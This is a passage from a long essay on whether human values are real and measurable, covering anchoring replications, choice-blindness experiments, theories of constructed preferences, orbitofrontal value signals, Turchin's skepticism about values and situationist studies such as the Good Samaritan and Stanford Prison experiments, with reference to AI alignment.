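In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found only very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with simple lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the second experiment with 116 students in Bologna, using the original recording of the noise. The students asked for 19.6 cents on average after considering 10 cents, and 25.2 after considering 50. The standardised difference was 0.26 (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71). Maniadis and colleagues estimate the original difference at 0.94 (0.50 to 1.38), but they had to work it out from the published tests because the original data are lost.

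They also calculate how much replication helps. If one in ten surprising hypotheses is true, and ten teams test each with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a hypothesis has only a 22% chance of being true after a first significant result. At least two successful replications would raise that to 91%.

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* before the replication appeared in print. They argued that its results were too imprecise to count as a failure, since the confidence interval included both zero and fairly large effects. Nearly half of the Bologna prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to push them down. Bologna students also responded less to the length of the tone, with prices rising by 84% from the shortest tone to the longest, compared with 134% in the original. The anchor raised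 prices by 29% in Bologna and 50% in the original, so its effect relative to that of duration was about the same in both.

This is a good argument against calling the replication a failure, and Maniadis and colleagues stress that theirs was one small experiment. It is a weaker defence of the original figure, because weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a difference of about 0.6, and the first study of a surprising effect tends to overstate it. Simonsohn and his colleagues also note that four of the original paper's five experiments on prices had p-values below 0.01, which selective reporting would be unlikely to produce. Simonsohn repeats the product experiment in his class every year, and the blog post reports a successful result for tickets to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld.

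Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the effects of anchors on factual estimates as robust but earlier results on preferences as inconsistent. They pooled earlier data and ran new replications to find out why. The difference between estimates and preferences matters because most anchoring research is about estimates, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and a person can be badly wrong about that without having any gap in her values.

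The newest and largest meta-analysis is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten. It covers 2,601 effects of all kinds, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. The average difference in these comparisons is 0.83 standard deviations, and it remains large after corrections for extensive publication bias. But the evidence suggests that effects are smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number and when people have a financial incentive to answer carefully. Both conditions held in the identity-number experiment. The effect of an anchor that looks informative is weaker evidence against settled preferences, because people can reasonably take a suggested price as a hint about quality.

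The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Replications have not contradicted the finding that choices are orderly, and an irrelevant number does sometimes shift prices, but a threefold difference caused by an identity number is probably not typical. A modest effect still shows that many people have no exact price in mind for a box of chocolates, though they may have a fairly narrow range.

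### Defending a choice nobody made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues reported an experiment that casts doubt on whether asking people to explain themselves is a better way to find out what they value. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

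Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the figure to no more than 26%. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those they gave for real choices. Johansson and Hall's group called the effect "choice blindness".

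People may have only slight preferences about attractiveness. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 statements about either general moral principles or current issues, such as government surveillance of email. When participants turned the page of the questionnaire, a hidden patch of glue removed two of the statements and exposed versions with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the state should be allowed to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should not. The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

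Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. Participants caught roughly half of the reversals, a much larger share than in the experiment with faces, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. People who had given strong ratings were more likely to notice a reversal.

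Some participants may have noticed a change and said nothing, or assumed that they had misread the statement the first time. People can also have a real opinion and fail to check a form. But the experiments are still a problem for any theory that identifies values with what a person approves of on reflection. Suppose the dieter rates self-control above pleasure, and a researcher secretly reverses her answer. If she then gives a thoughtful defence of pleasure, her reasons are coherent and sincere, but they don't reflect the value that produced her rating. Later work suggests that the defence can create a new opinion. In 2018 Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and two colleagues found that such false feedback shifted people's political attitudes for up to a week, and that the shift was larger when people had argued for the position.

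### Discovered or constructed

The economist Charles Plott proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis" in 1996. On his account, people have stable preferences but have to discover them through practice, feedback and incentives. Their choices are impulsive and easily influenced at first, but with enough experience settle on what they preferred all along. If he is right, the anchored prices show only that people have little practice at setting a price for listening to a noise.

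The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic held that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Their best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets, such as a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 20% chance of winning $45, each of which pays $9 on average. Many people choose the first if offered one of the two but put a higher price on the second. A natural explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. In a 1971 experiment with such bets, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Plott and David Grether repeated the work with real money in 1979, hoping to show that it did not apply to economics, but they found the same pattern.

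Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compared the possible views to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Plott's position is close to the first umpire's, but adds that perception improves with practice. Slovic and Lichtenstein's position is close to the third's.

Both views can explain why choices become stable, since people will keep acting on a preference whether they discovered it or constructed it and remember it. The test is whether people who start with different irrelevant numbers end up with the same answers. The first number should matter less and less if they are discovering a preference. If they are instead building on their earlier answers, those answers can settle permanently around different values.

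The noise auctions favour construction, since bids converged within groups but not across them. But nine rounds give people little experience, and there is evidence on the other side. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that preference reversals became rarer over repeated auctions. In field experiments by Jonathan Alevy, Craig Landry and John List, anchors affected some inexperienced consumers but had no detectable effect on experienced ones. A defender of construction can reply that traders copy what they see others pay, and so converge on a market price that need not be what any of them wanted beforehand. To rule this out, researchers would have to give people long experience of a good without letting them learn its price.

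Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) report in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers take a middle position, in which consumers construct preferences when they are new to a type of product and develop more stable ones with experience. This fits the results better than either extreme. It also means that the same person can have stable preferences about some things and not others. The dieter has eaten a lot of cake and probably already knows whether she likes it, but she may have no prior view about how many months of dieting a slimmer waist is worth.

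In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe cases in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had sampled it. In one case, the researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would attend if paid. The first group was later more willing to attend for free. The first question had presented the reading as a treat and the second as a chore. The reading may well have been ambiguous in this way, but most things people care about are not.

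### The inner rational agent

Economists can't simply treat people's choices as a guide to what is good for them if those choices depend on irrelevant numbers. A common response is to correct the choices for error and work with the preferences that remain. For example, some economists have proposed adjusting people's answers to medical questionnaires for their tendency to overweight losses and small probabilities. The adjusted answers fit the standard theory of rational choice, and the economists treat them as the patients' real preferences.

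In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach, which they called "preference purification". In their view, it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, which the shell distorts. But psychologists have found no such agent. They study attention, memory and feeling, and none of these has to work by distorting a consistent ranking.

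The three critics use a cafeteria example from Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in which a customer takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the display. Economists who want to help her would like to know which she prefers once they remove the influence of the display. If they imagine her with unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control, she no longer miscounts calories or forgets her plans. But there is no reason she should stop finding food more tempting when it is in front of her, since that isn't an error in reasoning. She might still want cake in one layout and fruit in the other, in which case the correction would not reveal a preference independent of the display.

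The same problem arises with the anchored prices. Suppose a student would pay $16 for the keyboard with one identity number and $56 with another. To remove the effect of the number, an economist has to say what she would pay without it. The noise experiment included a group that got no number, but we can't assume its average is unbiased, because those people also heard the tones in a particular order, which we know affects prices. Every way of asking has some order and wording, and calling one of them neutral requires the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong says we need to divide behaviour into planner and reward.

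The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner agent. If a woman with a nut allergy orders a cake without knowing that it contains nuts, her order is a poor guide to what she wants. We can tell this from her other aims and the facts about the cake alone. Hausman is right, and his reply justifies much ordinary advice. It works because the woman would cancel the order herself once she learned about the nuts. A student who learns that her identity number influenced her price has a reason to distrust that price, but she has not learned what to pay instead.

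B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel offer another solution, which doesn't assume hidden preferences. They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. Suppose the student always buys the keyboard at $16 or less and never at more than $56. By this rule, she gains from buying it at $10 and loses from buying it at $70, but between $16 and $56 the rule doesn't determine whether she gains or loses. If anchors have as small an effect as the replications suggest, this undecided range is narrower and the rule is more useful.

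Bernheim and Rangel allow some choices to be left out, such as those in which the person misunderstands the options, but the noise experiments show how hard it can be to decide which ones. Everybody had heard the tone, knew how long it would last and understood the payment, so the rule gives no grounds for discarding either the 40 cents some people asked for or the 60 cents others did. Sugden would stop trying to work out people's real preferences and instead judge economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they happen to want at the time. That avoids the inner agent, but it is little help in finding out what another person values.

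The dispute has recently reached AI research. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that most alignment work treats preferences as fixed targets, though an AI that asks questions or recommends things helps to form the preferences it is trying to learn. They propose to govern how people's preferences change under its influence, so that the changes remain coherent, reflectively endorsed and free of manipulation. Coherence is the easiest of these to check, but the people who priced the noise were also coherent, even though their prices had an arbitrary start. Reflective endorsement is a stronger requirement, though someone who defends a moral opinion she never held may appear to meet it. To recognise manipulation, a designer must be able to say which influences on a preference are legitimate, and can't learn that from a record of people's choices.

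## Value signals in the brain

The students who priced keyboards and noises may have had no exact price in mind, but their brains still produced an answer. If the brain gives each option a score before choosing, neuroscientists might measure those scores without relying on what people say or buy. Neural activity that tracks how much an option is worth is therefore the best candidate for what values physically are.

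### One scale for unlike goods

According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain scores each option on a single scale and then picks the one with the highest score. The score has to include everything that matters to the choice, including taste, amount, cost, delay and risk. The scale is also supposed to show how much better one option is than another, not only which is better.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed subjective scores in 1738 to explain a puzzle about a game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each ending adds 50 cents to the average winnings (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4), so the average is infinite, yet few people would pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli suggested that people care about the subjective value of money, which grows with the logarithm of the amount. Someone who scored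 the winnings this way would value the game at only $2.

Economists who use such scores usually claim only that people choose as if they had computed them. Milton Friedman compared such people to a billiards player who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain during economic choices, have mostly made the stronger assumption that the scores exist in the brain and produce the choice.

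### Monkeys and juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They inferred each juice's value to a monkey from the monkey's choices. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that is indifferent between three units of apple juice and one of grape juice, which means a unit of grape juice is worth three times as much to it as a unit of apple juice.

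Monkeys choose somewhat erratically when two offers are close in value. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to how often the monkey chose each juice at different ratios of the amounts offered, and found the ratio at which it would choose each juice half the time. In one case, a unit of the preferred juice, A, was worth 4.1 units of juice B. The table applies that ratio to invented offers, with all values in units of B.

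| Offer | Usual choice | Value of A on offer | Value of B on offer | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B | A | 4.1 | 2 | 4.1 |
| 1 A or 3 B | A | 4.1 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 4.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 A or 10 B | B | 4.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 A or 10 B | A | 12.3 | 10 | 12.3 |

The recordings included cells whose firing tracked each kind of value in the table. Some tracked the value of one juice on offer, and others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. A third group showed only which juice it chose. The cells that tracked chosen value are the best evidence for a common scale, because they should respond about equally to one unit of juice A and four units of juice B, which differ in both taste and amount.

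Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) report in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* that these three variables explained the recordings better than many others, including the difference between the two values and their sum. The activity also didn't depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so the cells are unlikely to have been merely preparing the movement.

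*The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) found that a cell's response to a juice did not usually depend on which other juice was available. This could explain why choices are mostly consistent, since a monkey that gives each juice the same value every time can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Other laboratories found cells that combined the amount of juice with its probability, its delay or the effort of getting it. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and cells in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked that trade-off too.

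### Human brain scans

Researchers can rarely record from single cells in people, so most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to neural activity. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 such studies, with 3,857 participants in total and a median of 17 per study. The outcomes in these studies included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. Bartra and colleagues included a comparison only if it was clear, without looking at the scans, which outcome people preferred.

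For each point in the brain, the researchers calculated the percentage of studies that reported an effect within 10 millimetres. They scattered the same number of effects at random 5,000 times to see how much clustering chance would produce. Of the 200 studies in which some activity rose with value, 42% reported this effect near the same point in the left striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning from reward. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is behind the forehead and includes part of the orbitofrontal cortex, 56% of these studies reported the effect. Of the 77 studies in which some activity rose as value fell, only 16% reported that opposite effect in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

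The anterior insula showed a mixture of positive and negative effects. Bartra and colleagues suggest that it responds to anything extreme, so a large win and a large loss would both increase its activity. Such a signal reflects arousal or salience, which is how strongly something stands out. In an experiment with only rewards, salience and value rise together, so they are easy to confuse. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the lower striatum showed mainly positive effects. This was true both when people made a decision and when they received the outcome, and for money as well as basic rewards such as food.

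These percentages measure how well studies agree on a location, not how strong the effect is. They also can't show that the same neurons respond to food and to money, because a sphere with a radius of 10 millimetres contains many millions of them.

*Economic value in the brain*, a later meta-analysis of 24 studies with 731 participants, examined only willingness to pay. The studies used the same random-price procedure as the experiment with identity numbers, and the prices people offered again correlated with activity in the left ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But an irrelevant number can shift these prices, so activity that correlates with them need not reflect anything more stable.

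### The case against value signals

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that neural activity correlates with value but doubt that the brain normally computes values to make choices. Many choices don't require computing values. Someone offered an orange or a car can decide by asking whether she is thirsty or needs to travel. A person looking for an apartment can compare rents, stop if one is clearly cheaper, and otherwise compare neighbourhoods. Such rules reproduce many patterns in how people choose between gambles, including some circular preferences. When experimenters let people uncover information piece by piece, people tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, rather than add up a total for each option.

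Bees choosing a nest site show how such a process can look like valuation. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and checks them badly. Scouts advertise the sites they like and compete for supporters until one site wins. An observer would find that the scouts' signals correlate with site quality, though no bee has worked out what any site is worth.

An animal can also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. In the "actor-critic" algorithm, one part learns how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole. The other part makes actions more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely if they turn out worse. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets the most juice available, but its weights don't show that the fourth lever is just as good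 as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, even though it could bring punishments but not rewards. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option and avoid the other in each pair. However, it also fits a value signal that scores each option against the average of its pair, since the worse rewarding option is then below average and the better punishing one above it.

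Hayden and Niv's next objection is that anything that influences choices will correlate with a value inferred from choices. A monkey probably pays more attention to a better juice, is more excited by it and moves faster to get it. A cell might also just identify the options. If it responds differently to three options for reasons unrelated to value, there is a one in three chance that its responses will rise or fall in order of value. With four options the chance is one in twelve. This is a serious problem for experiments with three or four options, but less so for the juice recordings, which used many amounts.

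Some signals also seem to come too late to be inputs to a choice. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found cells that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two options in turn and found that many cells encoded the difference in value once the second appeared. Hayden and Niv argue that such signals result from comparing the options, so they can't be the values that were compared.

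They call their deepest objection the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Even if some cells' firing matched value perfectly, as far as choices can show, researchers would need cases in which value and preference differ to prove that the cells track value and not just preference. But they have no measure of value apart from preference. For instance, experimenters can make people choose a snack more often by drawing their attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex also changes. It is unclear whether the snack has become more valuable to them or they just choose it more.

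Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether cells encode value on a common scale. If they do, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice shown together should produce the same response as a single offer of 0.1, even if the monkey has never seen the combination. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test. Passing it would show that the cells do more than identify familiar pictures. But cells that tracked the volume of juice would pass too, so combining different juices would be more informative.

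### Adaptation, stimulation and damage

*OFC two-component options*, a page on Schultz's website, describes experiments in which his group had monkeys choose between bundles of two juices, such as blackcurrant and grape. Responses in the orbitofrontal cortex followed the monkeys' indifference curves, which connect bundles that a monkey likes equally. As the monkeys drank and grew tired of grape juice, the curves and the responses changed together. Cells that tracked only volume would not respond this way, but cells that tracked attention or excitement might.

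Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already answered the objection about relative signals in 2011. They argue that Tremblay and Schultz's cells were adapting to the range of values on offer, much as eyes adjust to the light. Suppose a cell can add at most 20 spikes per second. If a monkey can get up to 5 drops of apple juice, each drop adds 4 spikes per second, and if it can get up to 10, each adds 2. If the brain compared raw firing rates, doubling the range would therefore halve the value it gave to apple juice. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range did not change monkeys' preferences, and concludes that a later step in the decision corrects for the adaptation. This is a good reply, but it means that nobody can tell what a drop is worth from a cell's firing rate without also knowing the range.

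Experiments that interfere with the brain are better at ruling out mere correlation. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues found that a weak electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value of individual offers and shifted monkeys' choices as predicted. A stronger current made the choices more erratic. On the S-shaped curve, a change in value moves the halfway point, while poorer comparison makes the curve flatter. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the values of the offers. This separation is harder to explain if the animal has only learned which action to take.

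*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* bears on the relativity problem. Monkeys favoured an offer more when it came second than when they saw both offers at once. Using neuronal recordings, the researchers traced this bias to the comparison of the offers rather than to the earlier signals for each offer's value. If they are right, choices can differ from what the value signals would predict. However, they had to treat choices between simultaneous offers as the standard, and someone could ask why those choices reveal the true value.

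Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex gives more ambiguous results. Normally, a monkey that has eaten its fill of one food switches to another. Monkeys with damage to the central part of the region switch much less, but Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that these monkeys keep their basic food preferences. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that the region isn't necessary for simple choices between outcomes whose value an animal has directly experienced. They favour the view that the region represents the structure of a task, which the animal uses to predict outcomes, including their value.

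People with damage to the region also made circular choices between foods, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, more often than a control group did. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare any values. But anything that makes choices more erratic will produce more circular choices. Someone who chose at random between the three pairs of A, B and C would make circular choices a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular.

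Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off a similar region in mice (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*). The relative value of two juices then changed erratically and the mice's choices became more variable, so the region affected more than how accurately the mice compared values. In 2024, Ethan Bromberg-Martin, Ilya Monosov and colleagues studied how monkeys trade juice against advance information about how much juice they will get. Cells in the lateral habenula, a small and evolutionarily ancient structure, combined the value of the juice with the value of the information and influenced the monkeys' decisions.

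The brain probably contains signals that combine different kinds of considerations and help produce choices, though they are not confined to one region. Hayden and Niv may still be right that the brain often chooses without them. Most of the evidence that the signals help produce choices comes from animals trained extensively on repeated choices between juices, a task where computing values is unusually easy and useful.

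### From juice to honesty

Even if the common-currency hypothesis is entirely correct, honesty is a different kind of value from the one a monkey's brain assigns to grape juice. The signal for juice falls as the monkey drinks, as a measure of how much it wants the next sip should. An honest woman doesn't value honesty less after a morning of telling the truth, and she still values it when she is asleep or has nothing to be honest about.

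Honesty can still affect the signal. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai mention an imaging study of hypothetical moral choices in which brain activity tracked a combination of how many lives were at risk and how likely a rescue was to succeed. If a woman finds a wallet, the score for returning it might well be higher than the score for keeping it. But a common currency merges all the reasons for an option into one number. The total would be the same if honesty contributed 5 points and fear of being caught 0, or the other way round. To find out whether she values honesty, neuroscientists would have to study whatever produces the score.

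### Three systems and one cake

The brain has more than one system that produces such scores, and the three that Muehlhauser distinguished (planning, habitual and reflexive) can score the same act differently. Suppose the dieter used to buy cake every evening but no longer enjoys it. Her planning system can predict this and score the cake at 0 immediately. Her habitual system learns only from experience, for example by moving its score a tenth of the way towards the reward she gets each time. If the score starts at 10 and the cake now gives her no reward, it is still 5.9 after five more cakes. The smell from the bakery may also trigger her reflexive system and draw her in, whatever the other two predict.

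Muehlhauser's early proposal was to count only the planning system when working out what people would want on reflection. He and Louie Helm wrote that each person may have a "hidden" utility function in that system. Behaviour doesn't consistently express it, because choices also depend on other systems. These are "blind" and "stupid" by comparison, and we wouldn't endorse their scores on reflection.

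Muehlhauser's rule gives the right answer for the cake, but it works less well for a shop assistant who hands back extra change without thinking. If she stopped to plan, she might realize that nobody would notice and keep the money. In that case her honesty is mostly a habit, and the rule would leave it out. People also plan carefully for things they wish they didn't want, as when a smoker packs enough cigarettes for a long journey. And a planning system has to score the outcomes it predicts, which may depend on the feelings the rule was supposed to exclude.

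Neuroscientists could discover which system controlled a choice, and perhaps how much each contributed. But Muehlhauser's rule also needs the normative assumption that the scores we would endorse on reflection are the ones that represent a person's values. Someone who thought a person's character lies in her habits would choose a different system.

### Values as learned concepts

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that human values are mainly concepts people learn from language and culture. He called the details speculative and expected many to be wrong. On his account, the brain builds a model of the world by learning to predict what it will see and hear. Because people talk so much about honesty, loyalty and fairness, these become prominent concepts in the model. Other circuits learn to attach reward to them, partly through praise and blame, and the reward shapes habits of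 thought and action. When basic needs are met, people can also use these concepts directly to plan, by asking what they should do.

Millidge's account explains some things that a momentary value signal does not. A concept of honesty can last for decades and apply to situations the person has never faced. A concept's appeal can also spread to other concepts by association. Someone who approves of one policy and constantly hears people mention a second one with it may come to approve of the second too, even if the two have no logical connection. He therefore expects people's values to be inconsistent, and thinks that philosophers who look for a coherent system behind them will fail.

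The account is more a synthesis of ideas from neuroscience and machine learning than a tested theory. It also wouldn't satisfy Turchin, who wants a theory of values to locate them in the brain, because it treats values as spread across concepts, the rewards attached to those concepts, and the resulting habits. As Millidge points out, these can conflict. A man who has given up a strict religion may still feel guilty about working on its holy day, years after he stopped believing it was wrong.

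## Whether values are objects, patterns or descriptions

Millidge describes a person's values as spread across concepts, rewards and habits that can conflict, and one might conclude that "values" is only a convenient word for all of these. Turchin took that view in a 2019 essay, arguing that human values are useful descriptions of behaviour and not real objects. If he is right, even a consistent and well-supported theory of values cannot be correct in the way that a theory of the liver can be.

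### Turchin's case against values

Turchin begins by distinguishing things from descriptions. If a programmer gives a machine a utility function, the function is in the code whether or not anyone looks for it. But if something only behaves a little like an agent, observers can describe it in more or less detail and get different results. Turchin compares this with a mountain that has several summits, which people may count as one, two or three mountains. He doesn't think that descriptions of people are arbitrary, and he accepts that what someone claims to prefer at a given moment is a fact about her. But he doubts that any deeper "true values" lie behind such claims.

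Turchin also argues that an observer could learn about someone's values from their thoughts, statements, behaviour or emotions, and that these sources may point to different values. A man might say he loves poetry and feel moved when he hears it, but not have opened a book of poems in ten years. Turchin adds that circumstances, moods, reflexes and other people often influence behaviour more than declared values do.

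Turchin's last main argument is that a man doesn't "have" a love of poetry the way he has a music file, which he can delete or give to a friend. To describe that love exactly, we would have to say how many hours he reads, which poets he likes and whether he would sit through a poetry slam. Turchin thinks a full description would end up covering the whole brain. He therefore recommends that AI safety researchers replace the idea of human values with something better, or at least use it very cautiously.

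The mountain example gives Turchin's argument less support than it needs. Geographers often count a summit as a separate mountain if it rises far enough above the lowest point on the ridge connecting it to a higher one. Suppose there are three summits, and the two lower ones rise 50 and 300 metres above those points. There are three mountains if the rule requires 30 metres, two if it requires 100, and one if it requires 500. Changing the rule changes the number of mountains but not the heights of the summits, and no sensible rule counts the valley as a summit. The argument about the word "have" is also weak, because a woman has a height even though it can't be detached from her and given to someone else.

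The disagreement between thoughts, declarations, behaviour and emotions is a more serious problem. Two thermometers can disagree and still measure the same temperature, if we can explain why one is wrong. But to say which source is wrong about a person's values, we need a normative assumption, such as trusting the dieter's regret more than her enjoyment. The four sources often agree, though, and Turchin doesn't estimate how often they disagree.

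### Students in a hurry

The argument about situations depends on experiments. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked 40 students at a Princeton seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials pass an injured man and an outsider stops to help him, and the others about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

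Of the 8 students with time to spare, 5 (63%) offered some form of help, compared with 10 of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and 1 of the 10 who were late (10%). If hurry made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large between the first and last groups, in the predicted direction, about 3% of the time.

Of those preparing to discuss the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those preparing to talk about something else, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is poor evidence that thinking about helping has no effect, because an experiment of this size would fail to detect a true difference of 24 percentage points about two times in three. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the results didn't justify concluding that the parable had no effect.

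The experiment also didn't measure how much the students valued helping people. The questionnaires were about kinds of religious belief, such as whether a student treated religion as a means to other ends or as a search for meaning. None of these predicted who would help. But among the 16 who did, those less inclined to see religion as a search were more likely to insist on help the man had declined, such as taking him for coffee.

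The late students did not necessarily act against their values either. In interviews afterwards, almost all of them recalled that the man might have needed help, but many had not worked this out as they passed him. Others arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson suggest that these students felt torn between the man and the experimenter who was waiting for them. Stanford SPARQ, a centre for applied social psychology, likewise explains that people who are short of time have to choose between helping and their other goals.

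Batson and colleagues tested this explanation in 1978 with another 40 students. Only 10% stopped to help among those who were late and thought the experimenter needed their data, compared with 80% among those who had plenty of time and thought their data hardly mattered. Hurry made much less difference when the data were unimportant. This suggests that the late students had at least two values, helping a stranger and keeping a commitment, and that the situation determined which one they acted on.

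### The ceiling on prediction

Turchin also relies on Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett's book *The Person and the Situation*, which puts the highest correlation between a person's traits or past behaviour and what that person does in a new situation at about 0.3. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, from a personality textbook, traces such limits to Walter Mischel in 1968 and to Nisbett, who put the limit at 0.4 in 1980. With a correlation of 0.3, someone above the median on a trait would have only about a 60% chance of being above the median in the behaviour, if both measures followed a normal distribution.

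But situations don't predict behaviour much better. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of famous experiments on situations into correlations and got roughly 0.4. A 2003 summary of a century of social psychology found an average effect of only 0.21. In the seminary experiment, being in a hurry correlated at −0.37 with whether students helped and at −0.42 with how much they helped. Even these figures may be too high. Funder and Ozer (2019) warn in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that a correlation of 0.40 or more in psychology is probably a gross overestimate and will rarely appear in large samples or replications.

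The ceiling also applies to single acts. Suppose people's behaviour on any two occasions correlates at only 0.2. By the formula for Cronbach's alpha, their average behaviour over 20 occasions would correlate at 0.83 with their average over another 20. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that averages over many occasions are much more stable than single acts. *Wrapping It Up*, from the same W. W. Norton textbook, adds that consistency means keeping one's differences from other people, even when one's own behaviour changes with the situation. A generous woman may give less when she is in a hurry but still give more than other people in a hurry.

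Correlations also leave out whatever people have in common. Anyone could have predicted that no student would rob the man in the doorway, and it seems none did. But this prediction adds nothing to a correlation, because the students didn't differ in this respect. The research behind the ceiling therefore can't detect values that nearly everyone shares, even though these may be the best predictors of behaviour.

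Turchin could reply that people overrate the importance of character. *Swimming upstream against the fundamental attribution error* (Pietromonaco and Nisbett, 1982) reports that people who were told about the seminary results generalised only weakly from them. Our everyday confidence in explaining behaviour by people's values is therefore not good evidence that the explanations are right, though it isn't evidence that people have no values either.

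### The Stanford Prison Experiment

Turchin calls the Stanford Prison Experiment the "most famous example" of situations outweighing values. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned about two dozen male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. He planned to run it for two weeks but stopped after six days because some guards had become abusive. Textbooks long presented the study as proof that a role can overwhelm an ordinary person's values.

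In 2019 Thibault Le Texier used the archives of the Stanford prison experiment to show that Zimbardo's team had given the guards rules and suggestions for how to treat the prisoners, and that the student who played the warden had urged a reluctant guard to be tougher. Some guards may have thought they were helping the research by being harsh. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland found in 2007 that an advertisement for a study of "prison life" attracted more aggressive and less empathetic volunteers than an otherwise identical one without those words. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran a similar mock prison with the BBC and reported in 2006 that their guards did not readily take on the role.

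Zimbardo rejected much of this criticism, and television cameras may have influenced the guards in the BBC study. But if Zimbardo's experimenters encouraged the abuse, his study can't show that the role of guard alone produced it.

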